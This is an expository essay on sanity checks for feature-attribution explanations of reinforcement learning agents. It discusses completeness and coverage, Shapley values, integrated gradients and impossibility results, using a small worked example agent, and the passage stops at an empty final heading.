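# Sanity checks for explanations of reinforcement learning agents: should attributions add up to the predicted value and cover every feature?

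## What is being explained, and what a sanity check is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents store what they have learned in large neural networks, and nobody can tell why an agent chose an action just by reading the network's weights. Researchers have proposed many ways to explain these agents. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. One family of methods produces attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each feature of what the agent observes contributed to something the agent computed. It is harder to know whether to believe these numbers than to produce them. A first test is to check whether they add up to the output they explain and whether they leave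 out any feature or output.

### A small agent

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The state is a list of state features, such as a position or a speed. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes on the next step and as 8.1 if it comes two steps after that. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A Q-value is the return the agent predicts if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards.

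Suppose an agent observes three state features (position, velocity and colour) and chooses between two actions, left and right. Its Q-values are:

Q(left) = 2 × position + position × velocity

Q(right) = 4 × velocity

In the state where all three features equal 1, Q(left) is 3 and Q(right) is 4. Under a greedy policy, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so here it goes right. Colour appears in neither formula, so it never affects what the agent does. Real trained agents often use a neural network with a very large number of weights instead of these two formulas.

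### From one number to a table

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution for a network with a single output as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame a cause are comparing, at least implicitly, with a case where that cause is absent. For image recognition, they propose a black image as the baseline. For the small agent, an obvious choice is the state in which every feature is 0 and both Q-values are also 0.

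An agent with two actions has two outputs, and a feature need not play the same part in both. One list is therefore too short. The attribution has to be a table, with one row per feature and one column per output:

| State feature | Share in Q(left) | Share in Q(right) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.5 | 0 |
| Velocity | 0.5 | 4 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 |

In the column for Q(right), velocity gets all the credit because it is the only feature in the formula. In the column for Q(left), position gets 2 from its own term. The remaining 1 comes from position × velocity, and neither feature produces any of it alone, so we have to choose how to divide it. The table gives half to each feature.

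Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply two well-known methods to the same product of two features, and both split the credit evenly. One is the Shapley value, a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. The other is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced and which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey then move the baseline to an input where the first feature already equals 1, and integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second. On the small agent, the same move, to a baseline with position 1 and velocity 0, reduces position's share in Q(left) from 2.5 to 0. Both answers are valid for the same agent, because each compares the input with a different baseline. So even a reader who knows the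 agent's formula cannot determine a single correct attribution without first choosing a baseline.

People often want a single number per feature, and the easy way to get one is to add across the columns. An appendix to *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), whose use case is industrial compressed air, does this with Shapley values indexed by feature and output. For the small agent, this would give 2.5 for position and 4.5 for velocity. These add up to 7, but none of the agent's actions has a predicted return of 7.

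Adding a feature's attributions across actions can cancel them completely when the outputs are action probabilities. The probabilities must sum to one, so a feature that raises the probability of one action lowers the combined probability of the others. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing the direction of its destination and the distance to it. They calculate that the direction on the sign at the first junction contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right and −0.25 to the probability of turning left. These contributions sum to zero, even though the vehicle uses the direction to decide which way to turn.

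### The checks in words

Completeness requires attributions to add up to the output minus the baseline. It applies to each column separately, and the table above meets it because the left column sums to 3 and the right column to 4.

Input coverage requires every feature to affect at least one output, so in a correct table no feature's row is all zeros. Output coverage requires every output to depend on at least one feature, so no column is all zeros. The small agent meets output coverage but fails input coverage, because colour affects none of its outputs.

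The table is still correct. Its colour row is empty because the agent ignores colour, and an accurate explanation should show that. Input coverage, as worded, describes the agent. Failing it tells a designer who meant colour to matter (a red light, say) something useful about the agent, and is good news for a designer who wanted colour to be irrelevant. Completeness, by contrast, compares an explanation with an output, so a failure counts against the explanation. Sarpong and Commey draw a related distinction between interpretability, which they treat as a property of a model, and attribution, which splits up a single prediction. If coverage required explanations to give every feature some credit somewhere, an explanation of this agent could satisfy it only by including something false.

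Moving 0.5 from position to colour in the left column produces such a false report. The column still sums to 3 and no row or column is empty, so the table now passes all three checks even though it credits colour, which the agent never uses.

A smaller problem is that a table for one state can be misleading about coverage. When velocity is 0, its row is all zeros, even though the agent relies on velocity in almost every other state.

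### Why test explanations this way

Anyone can check the small agent's table against its two formulas, but with a trained network there is usually nothing to check an explanation against. Suppose an explainer (a method that takes an agent and a state and returns an explanation) marks the score counter in the corner of a game screen as the main reason for a move. An observer can't tell whether the explainer has found a real fault, because the agent has picked up an odd habit of watching the score, or whether the explainer is broken.

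Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguishes between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and the side effects of altering the input. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties that an attribution method ought to have whatever the model. One can prove whether a method has these properties without knowing the correct attribution for any particular input. One property they discuss is completeness, which they call "a sanity check that the attribution method is somewhat comprehensive in its accounting".

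Judging an explanation by eye is a poor substitute for a sanity check. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares two attribution maps for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients assigned high attributions to the blank space in the middle of the digit, while a method that blanks out one pixel at a time did not. The first map looks better because the blank middle is a good clue that the digit is a zero. The study tested that impression by deleting pixels in the order each map ranked them. Once about twenty or more pixels were deleted, the network's output did change more under the integrated gradients ranking. The study still concludes that, except where a network behaves linearly, each method it considers gives only a partial explanation.

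*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did much to popularize the phrase "sanity checks" in this field. A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each region of the input influences an output. The paper's first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The second retrains the network on shuffled labels, so it has only noise to learn. A map that barely changes in either test cannot be explaining what the network learned.

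Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps looked plausible but resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness by construction, gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized. An attribution map can evidently have the correct sum and still mislead the viewer.

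Adebayo and colleagues argue only that a user can safely reject a method if it ignores something the task depends on. This makes the check a necessary condition, which every correct explanation meets, rather than a sufficient one, which only correct explanations meet. Sarpong and Commey say explicitly that the randomisation tests are necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. The doctored table with credit for colour shows that completeness and coverage are not sufficient either.

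When a sanity check is an experiment, even its rejections can be challenged. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit and a random network's map may highlight it too, so the similarity between the maps can't be used to judge the method. They instead built tasks with known answers. In one, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it highlighted the right object for each model and its maps differed visibly from the random network's.

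They worry that a sanity check, even when done carefully, may be "too weak a necessary condition" to separate good methods from mediocre ones. The first half of this criticism doesn't apply to completeness, because once the output and the baseline are fixed, checking the sum is arithmetic and the result doesn't depend on the task. The second half does apply, because many different tables have the same column totals. Whether every correct explanation has to add up is a separate question, and someone who only wants to know which feature mattered most may not need the total.

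### What reinforcement learning adds

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that the lack of ground truth for checking explanations is a bigger problem with reinforcement learning agents. They review work on agents that play Atari games and find weak substitutes for verification. One team confirmed its saliency maps only in an experiment where it had planted the important feature itself. Another compared maps with the eye movements of human players, which are evidence about people rather than about the agent.

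Maier and colleagues respond by rebuilding the Atari console in software so that gradient-based explainers can run on it. Their two versions match the reference emulator bit for bit on all 64 games they support. The rebuilt console is valuable for testing explainers because it is a complex system whose every step is known. But an agent trained to play on it would be as opaque as before, since only the console's mechanism is known.

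The table accounts for several outputs but not for delayed reward. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts supervised learning, which typically concerns single predictions, with an agent's sequence of interactions with its environment. The 4 in the small agent's velocity row stands for reward that may arrive on the next step or fifty steps later, and the table doesn't show which.

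*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses Crafter, an open-world game that requires long-term planning, partly because actions there can depend on long-horizon context. It trains three policies with different reward schemes: one policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The first two might well walk towards the same rock for different reasons. The study treats attributions from SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values, as useful but possibly noisy evidence. Its verification step uses only tools whose results can be checked against the policy's own decisions.

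A Q-value is a forecast, so it can be wrong. If the small agent goes right and collects a return of 1, its prediction of 4 was badly off, but the table still adds up to 4. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate three things that one might explain: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what follows from it) and predictions (what the agent or an observer expects to follow). In their vehicle example, a feature can help to explain one of these without helping to explain another. At the first junction the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, so the direction on the sign helps to explain the behaviour. The direction contributes nothing to the outcome, because the road to the left is exactly as long. The distance on the sign can inform a prediction of how much of the journey is left, even if the vehicle never uses it to choose a turn.

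Their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), has a starker case, in which a feature matters to an agent by making it do worse. In one square of a small grid, knowing the horizontal coordinate is enough for the agent to pick the best action, while knowing the vertical coordinate makes the best action less likely.

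## The case for attributions that add up to the predicted value

Completeness is a single equation. Write φᵢ for the share that an explainer gives to state feature i, Q for the Q-value being explained, and Q₀ for the baseline, which is the Q-value with the features absent or set to reference values. With n features, the attribution is complete if

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = Q − Q₀

The equation applies to each action separately. Shares may be negative, because a feature can lower a Q-value. Game theorists call the requirement that shares add up "efficiency". Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, include it in their definition of an additive feature attribution, which excludes any rule whose shares don't add up.

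The main reason to want completeness is that it leaves no part of the difference between the prediction and its baseline unexplained. If a Q-value is 3 above its baseline and the attributions add up to 2, a third of the difference is unexplained, and the reader can't tell whether the missing 1 belongs to a feature that got too little credit or to one that got none. If the attributions add up to 4, the explainer has probably counted something twice.

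A complete attribution is also measured in the same units as the predicted return. A share of 2.5 means 2.5 units of predicted return, whether the reward counts points in a game or money saved on electricity. Many explainers produce scores that only rank the features, so doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The shares in a complete attribution can't be rescaled this way because they would no longer add up to the required total, unless that total is zero.

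When attributions share the same units, readers can compare them across actions. The small agent prefers right, with a Q-value of 4, to left, with a Q-value of 3. Subtracting the left column of its table from the right column gives −2.5 for position, which favours left, +3.5 for velocity, which favours right, and 0 for colour. These differences sum to 1, the gap between the two Q-values. If an explainer had instead rescaled each column so that its largest entry was 1, as one might do to draw a heat map, the same subtraction would give −1 for position and +0.8 for velocity, and the reader would conclude that the agent prefers left. Even with complete attributions, the comparison works only because both columns use the same baseline state, in which every feature is 0.

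### The Shapley axioms

Completeness alone doesn't determine each feature's share of the predicted value. The best-known way to determine the shares comes from cooperative game theory, where players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. For each group S of players, v(S) is the payoff they could earn without the others. To explain an agent, we treat the state features as the players and let v(S) be the Q-value when only the features in S are known.

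Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Passing a vote takes a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it together but none can alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a loss into a win. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the three values add up to 1, the value assigned to a passed vote. The Banzhaf value, an alternative measure, averages a party's effect equally over all groups of other parties. Each party gets 1/2, because it changes the result for two of the four groups it could join. These values add up to 1.5, which exceeds the value of the passed vote.

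Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all features) − v(no features). This is completeness.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two games, each feature's share in it is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two games.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every group containing neither of them get equal shares.
- The null-feature axiom, which Beechey and colleagues call nullity: a feature that makes no difference to any group gets zero.

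Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four. Its formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null-feature axiom allow only one rule. Any game can be broken into parts called Harsanyi dividends, which Hiraki and colleagues use to compare their own rule with the Shapley value. Each part belongs to one group of features and appears only when every member of that group is present. For the small agent, with absent features set to 0, Q(left) has a part of 2 that belongs to position alone and a part of 1 that belongs to position and velocity together. Linearity lets us share out each part separately.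 Features outside a part's group are null features and get nothing. Features inside the group are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency fixes their total. Position therefore gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and velocity gets 0.5, so the attributions for left are (2.5, 0.5, 0). Q(right) has only one part, a 4 that belongs to velocity, so its attributions are (0, 4, 0).

The proof uses all four axioms, so someone who rejects one of them need not accept the Shapley value as the only candidate. The shares also depend on v, so two people who accept every axiom will get different shares if they disagree about what the Q-value would be with velocity unknown.

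### Integrated gradients

A gradient lists how quickly an output changes as each feature changes slightly. The simplest way to turn it into an attribution is to multiply each entry by the value of its feature, a method known as gradient times input. For Q(left) = 2 × position + position × velocity, the gradient is 2 + velocity for position and position for velocity. In the state where every feature equals 1, the shares are (3, 1, 0). They add up to 4, but Q(left) is 3, because the method counts the whole product term twice, once for position and once for velocity. Q(right) contains no product, so its shares, (0, 4, 0), add up to the correct value.

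Integrated gradients avoids the double counting by measuring the gradient all the way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x instead of only at x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Q/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The number α measures progress along the straight line, from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual one. If the reference input is zero, all three features of the small agent equal α at each point on the line. The gradient of Q(left) is 2 + α with respect to position and α with respect to velocity. Over the path, these average 2.5 and 0.5, so the attribution is (2.5, 0.5, 0). For Q(right), the gradient with respect to velocity is 4 everywhere, which gives (0, 4, 0). Both attributions agree with the Shapley values.

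As α goes from 0 to 1, the Q-value moves from Q₀ to Q, and at every point its rate of change is the sum of one term per feature. Integrated gradients adds up each feature's term along the way to get that feature's share, so the shares sum to the whole change, Q − Q₀.

In practice a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness helps users catch numerical errors that nobody would notice from the shares alone. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient to approximate the integral within 5%. On the small agent, using the gradient at the end of each of 20 steps gives shares of 2.525 and 0.525, which sum to 3.05, or 1.7% too high. With a single step, the calculation becomes gradient times input and the sum is 4. A user who doesn't know how many steps a network needs can compare the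 sum with Q − Q₀ and add steps until the two are close.

Sundararajan and colleagues built their method around two other axioms. Sensitivity requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature gets a nonzero share. Plain gradients can violate this. If a Q-value rises with fuel until the tank is half full and then stays flat, the gradient for fuel is zero at a full tank, although the Q-value is much higher than it would be with an empty one. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs for every input get equal attributions. Most methods known at the time violated at least one of these axioms.

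Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that these axioms uniquely determine the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies any one of several sets of axioms. One set consists of linearity, completeness, a dummy axiom (a feature gets zero if the output doesn't depend on it) and symmetric monotonicity, which roughly means that if the output is more sensitive to one feature than to another, the first can't get a smaller share.

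Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, and each is the only method that satisfies its own set of axioms, but they don't always agree. Take a Q-value equal to position squared times velocity, again with both features at 1 and a reference input of zero. The Q-value is zero unless both features are nonzero, so their Shapley values are 1/2 each. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to position, which is squared, and 1/3 to velocity. Both pairs add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. Sarpong and Commey hold that which of two such explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

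Some researchers would drop completeness from the list. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness and sensitivity intuitive but overly restrictive, and shows that imposing completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Suppose a Q-value equals 5 in every state. No feature ever changes it, so the null-feature axiom gives every feature zero, but without a baseline to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to 5. The paper keeps only linearity. It starts with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, because it considers them simple enough to explain with confidence, and combines their attributions into attributions for a whole model. The contradiction is a good reason to state the baseline every time, but it isn't an argument against completeness with a baseline, which both Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy.

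### The equal-split explainer

An explainer could divide the difference between the Q-value and the baseline equally among the features, without accounting for how the agent uses them. For the small agent, it would give each feature an attribution of 1 for left and about 1.33 for right.

| Explainer | Q(left): position, velocity, colour | Sum (should be 3) | Q(right): position, velocity, colour | Sum (should be 4) |
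|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Equal split | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 4 |

Equal split passes the completeness check for every agent in every state. Gradient times input fails it for left, although it correctly attributes more to position than to velocity and nothing to colour. Judging by the sums alone would therefore favour equal split, even though only gradient times input is informative.

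Equal split also satisfies linearity and symmetry. Of the four Shapley axioms, only the null-feature axiom excludes it, because equal split gives colour a share of a Q-value that colour can't affect. This axiom, which people tend to treat as an afterthought, is therefore the one that requires attributions to reflect how the agent uses each feature. It is harder to test than completeness, which takes one addition, because showing that a feature never changes the output means trying it in combination with the other features.

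Completeness places only one condition on the n shares, so with 36 features, 35 of them can be chosen freely. This is the underlying problem, as it was with the doctored table that credited colour.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out at least one function that the recipient, who already knows the prediction, still considered possible. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction rules out nothing, so the paper calls it trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model. Equal split is close to trivial by this definition, because someone who knows the Q-value can learn only the baseline from the shares.

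### Making the shares add up after training

Nobody would use equal split on purpose, but FastSVERL, the method introduced in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, includes a version of it. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because 36 features have about 69 billion subsets and each subset needs its own average over the states the agent visits. FastSVERL instead trains a neural network to predict the values.

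The network takes a state and outputs one number per feature. (When the explanation concerns the probability of an action, the network takes the action as well.) In training, the program repeatedly draws a state and a subset of its features and looks up how far the output moves from the baseline when only those features are known. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that movement and the sum of the predicted shares of the features in the subset. The draws favour very small and very large subsets, in proportions that come from the Shapley formula. They never include the full set of features, so training doesn't force the shares to add up to the total. FastSVERL adds a correction afterwards:

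corrected share = predicted share + (Q − Q₀ − sum of all predicted shares) / n

Suppose the network predicts attributions of (2.2, 0.5, 0) for the small agent's Q(left). These add up to 2.7, which is 0.3 too low, so the correction adds 0.1 to each feature to give (2.3, 0.6, 0.1). The sum is now 3, and position is closer to its true share of 2.5. But velocity, which was correct, is now too high, and colour gets credit even though it has no effect.

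There are still good mathematical reasons for the correction. The true Shapley values add up to the total, and shifting every share by the same amount is the smallest change that makes the estimated shares do so too. This shift can't increase the summed squared error, which falls from 0.09 to 0.06 in the example. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to the best possible solution and then corrected, gives exact Shapley values in every state the policy visits.

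Hiraki and colleagues prevent null features from receiving credit. For each feature, they average the effect of adding it when no other feature is present and the effect of removing it when all the others are. They then divide the remainder of the total equally among the features for which at least one of these effects isn't zero. This takes 2n + 2 evaluations, or 74 for 36 features. The result equals the Shapley values whenever the output has no parts that need three or more features at once, which is true of the small agent. However, a feature that matters only in groups of intermediate size can get zero when it should get some credit.

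However the remainder is distributed, the sum is no longer evidence that the attributions are correct. FastSVERL's corrected shares add up exactly whether the network has had a million training updates or none. The paper describes the predictions of a freshly initialised network as near zero. If every predicted share is zero, the correction gives each feature an equal part of the total, so an untrained FastSVERL network is in effect the equal-split explainer.

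One of the paper's experiments shows that attributions can have the correct sum and still be inaccurate. An agent learned to play a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind while the explanation network was being trained. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error in the Shapley values rose sharply when the agent's play was improving fastest, because the network was still explaining an older agent. With 10 or 50, the error stayed relatively low. Monitoring only the corrected sum would not have revealed this difference.

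Separate evidence that FastSVERL's shares are right comes from the small Mastermind game, which has few enough features (8) and states (53) to compute exact Shapley values. The mean squared error of the approximations, averaged over all states and features, fell below 0.01. This is a good result on a direct test of the individual shares, though the average can hide larger errors in particular states. Explanations that used estimated intermediate quantities were less accurate than those that used exact ones, as expected.

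Exact values can't feasibly be computed for games with 24 to 36 features. The paper reports that training converged reliably, with final losses for the Shapley network between about 0.001 and 0.002, but notes that this loss doesn't measure accuracy against the truth. The Shapley network learns to explain a second network's estimates of how the agent would act with some features unknown, and those estimates may be wrong. In one position shown from the largest game, rows of the board the agent hadn't used yet received neutral shares. If this held across many positions, I would consider it stronger evidence than a correct sum, because the correction pushes unused features away from zero whenever the shares don't already add up to the predicted value.

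### The impossibility theorem

Exact Shapley values satisfy every axiom, but they don't settle whether the Q-value would rise or fall if position increased a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that for this kind of question, a method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing.

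Two agents are enough to show the idea. In both, only position affects the Q-value of moving left:

Agent A: Q(left) = 2 × position

Agent B: Q(left) = 6 × position up to position 0.5, and 4 − 2 × position beyond it

Both agents' Q-values are 0 at position 0 and 2 at position 1. With a reference input of zero, position must get a share of 2 for both agents, because the shares have to add up to 2 and no other feature matters. But if position increases from 1 to 1.1, agent A's Q-value rises to 2.2 and agent B's falls to 1.8. A user who sees only the Q-value and its attribution can't tell the two agents apart.

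The theorem uses two probabilities to measure the user's success. Sensitivity (the statistical term, not the axiom of that name) is the lowest probability, over all models with a certain behaviour, that the user correctly reports it. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models without the behaviour, that the user correctly reports its absence. Somebody who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and guessing with any other probability also gives a total of 1. By the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can raise the total above 1. For example, agents A and B have the same attribution, so the user must give the same answer with the same probability for both, and whatever makes the user right more often about A makes them wrong more often about B.

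The same construction works in general under two assumptions. First, the models the user considers possible must include functions that can bend as agent B's does, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about, so that the function has room to bend between the two. The argument extends from one feature to many by linearity. If a Q-value is a sum of one term per feature, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each feature the change in its own term between baseline and input. Each term can then behave in any way near the input and be adjusted further away to produce the required change.

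Gradient times input failed the completeness check on the small agent, but it distinguishes these two agents, giving +2 for agent A and −2 for agent B at position 1. It can do this because it uses the slope at the input, which is what the question is about, whereas completeness ties attributions to the change in predicted value between the baseline and the input.

This worst-case result shows that a user who knows only that the model is a neural network has no guarantee, but not that trained agents usually resemble agent B. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to practical tasks, including detecting spurious features and recourse, which is finding a change to the input that would produce a better outcome. For an agent, recourse might mean finding a change in the state that would raise its predicted return, and a large positive share for position doesn't guarantee that increasing it would help.

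### What restores the missing information

A defender of completeness can reply that the attribution of 2 is correct for both agents, because moving from position 0 to position 1 raises both Q-values by 2, and an attribution is only meant to account for the difference from the baseline. This reply is right, so the theorem doesn't show any error in the shares. It does show that a positive share doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, although users find that reading very natural.

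Another answer is to assume more about the model. If we knew that the slope of the Q-value never varied by more than 1 between the reference input and the actual one, we could infer from a share of 2 that a small increase in position would raise the Q-value. The average slope over that distance is 2, so the slope at the actual input would have to be at least 1. This assumption would rule out Agent B, whose slope drops from 6 to −2.

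Günther and colleagues develop this into a general theory. They take the functions that the recipient considers possible and that give the right prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this smaller set has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than the original set. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because the rest could still behave in almost any way.

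By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a prediction. It becomes informative if the recipient also knows that the tree is shallow. Earlier work had shown that SHAP recovers the components of linear models and of models that add up separate functions of each feature. Plain gradients are also uninformative over all differentiable functions, because a function can have a tiny ripple at the point in question, but they are informative over functions whose slopes and curvature stay small. So the advantage of gradient times input over the complete methods in the example of agents A and B also depends on the absence of ripples, unless one cares only about infinitesimal changes.

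They also consider enriching the explanation instead of restricting the model. A developer could certify that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input, and they prove that this can restore information for gradients. They conclude that explanations of single predictions work only when the function is already simple, although people want explanations most when it isn't. Their proofs don't cover reinforcement learning agents specifically, but a deep Q-network with no known limits on its slopes is much closer to the case where explanations fail than to a shallow tree.

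A function's simplicity may not be enough to make its attributions useful, depending on what one requires of them. The impossibility results of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on functions with many linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts these with its own theorems, which show that a list of one share per feature can't model even extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The small agent has a mild form of the problem. The shares of velocity and position in Q(left) are 0.5 and 2.5, but setting velocity to 0 lowers Q(left) by 1, and setting position to 0 lowers it by 3. This doesn't contradict Günther and colleagues, who ask only that an explanation narrow down the possibilities, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* requires the shares to reproduce what the function does. Its proposed remedy is a network that learns groups of features and attributes its output to the groups.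 For Q(left), crediting 2 to position alone and 1 to the pair would correctly predict the effect of setting either feature to 0.

The most direct remedy is to query the model. Evaluating Q(left) at position 1.1 gives 2.2 for agent A and 1.8 for agent B, which settles the question that no complete and linear attribution could. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has a concrete question, evaluating the model many times can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. Anyone who can run a trained agent's network can change a number in the state and read off the new Q-value. The question must be definite, though, and one new evaluation answers a question about one change to one feature. If each of 36 features could take just two values, covering every combination would take about 69 billion evaluations, the same number that makes exact Shapley values impractical.

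## The case for covering every feature and every output

Attributions can add up to the Q-value exactly and still leave out a feature the agent relies on. The coverage conditions address such gaps. Each condition has one version for the agent and another for the explanation, and it is important to specify which is meant.

For an agent, the conditions are:

- Input coverage: for every feature, there is a state in which changing that feature alone changes the Q-value of at least one action.
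- Output coverage: for every action, there are two states in which its Q-value differs, so no output is constant.

For an explanation, we choose a set of states, such as those the agent visits in a thousand episodes, and compute the attribution table in each one:

- Input coverage: no feature has a row of zeros in every table.
- Output coverage: no action has a column of zeros in every table.

An output that isn't constant must depend on at least one feature. If Q(left) is 3 in one state and 5 in another, then changing the first state into the second one feature at a time must alter Q(left) at some step.

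Both versions consider many states because a single state can hide a feature's influence. Suppose an agent brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle. When both detect one, changing either reading alone makes no difference, but each reading matters when the other sensor detects nothing. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) uses optimisation to construct pairs of features where either one is enough to produce the full output, and holds that a good explanation should credit both equally.

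Adding up the absolute values in a row shows whether the row is empty. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) does this for a model that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos. It arranges the attributions in a three-by-three table and measures a variable's importance by adding its absolute attributions across all three forecasts. For the vehicle whose road sign contributed +0.25 to turning right and −0.25 to turning left, this method gives the sign an importance of 0.5 instead of 0.

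Researchers have proposed requirements close to each of the two conditions, but the pair doesn't seem to have an established source as criteria for explainers. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, describes the sensitivity axiom, one of the two axioms behind integrated gradients. This axiom is stricter than input coverage, which a single nonzero entry anywhere satisfies. The survey uses "completeness" in a different sense, to mean that an explanation describes the whole model, and found no metric that assesses this for attributions.

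The requirement most similar to output coverage applies to rewards. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) splits an agent's reward into several parts that add up to the whole, and requires each part to be nonzero in at least one state. Without this requirement, the sum would still be correct if one part held the entire reward and the others were always zero.

### What an empty row or column can reveal

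Suppose an agent's designers have paid for a sensor, and its row is empty in every state they test. The agent may never have learned to use the sensor, in which case they could remove it or retrain the agent. Or the explainer may be unable to detect how the agent uses it. In either case, the designers would want to know about the empty row, and column sums alone wouldn't reveal it.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) trains a simpler model, a linear model tree, to imitate an agent that steers a vessel to its berth, and uses the tree to explain the agent. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the results determine which linear formula it uses. The explanations use only the formula, although the paper concedes that the tests are intuitively relevant, so they can miss a feature that matters only in the tests.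 For example, a tree might test whether a traffic light is red and apply one formula in position and velocity if it is, and another if it isn't. The light would affect the output but get no attribution in any state.

If an action's column is empty, that action has no explanation, and the other columns can't provide one. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the Shapley axioms to models with several outputs and shows that they require a separate explanation for each output. A feature's share of Q(left) therefore contains no information about Q(right).

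Explaining each output separately can mislead when one output feeds into another. *Shapley Chains* (2023) studies models that use the prediction of one condition as an input to the prediction of the next. In its medical example, separate explanations give two features no credit for predicting psoriasis, because their connection to it is indirect. A reader might conclude that psoriasis depends mainly on environment and genetics, which patients can't change. The coverage conditions wouldn't catch this error because they only detect rows and columns that are entirely empty. Here, other features have credit in the psoriasis column, and the two neglected features can get credit in other columns.

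A column may also be empty for a good reason. If the small agent had a third action, quit, that ended the episode with a reward of 0, the correct Q-value of quitting would be 0 in every state, so its column should be empty. The agent would still quit when the Q-values of left and right were both negative, and the left and right columns would show why those values were negative.

### What completeness guarantees

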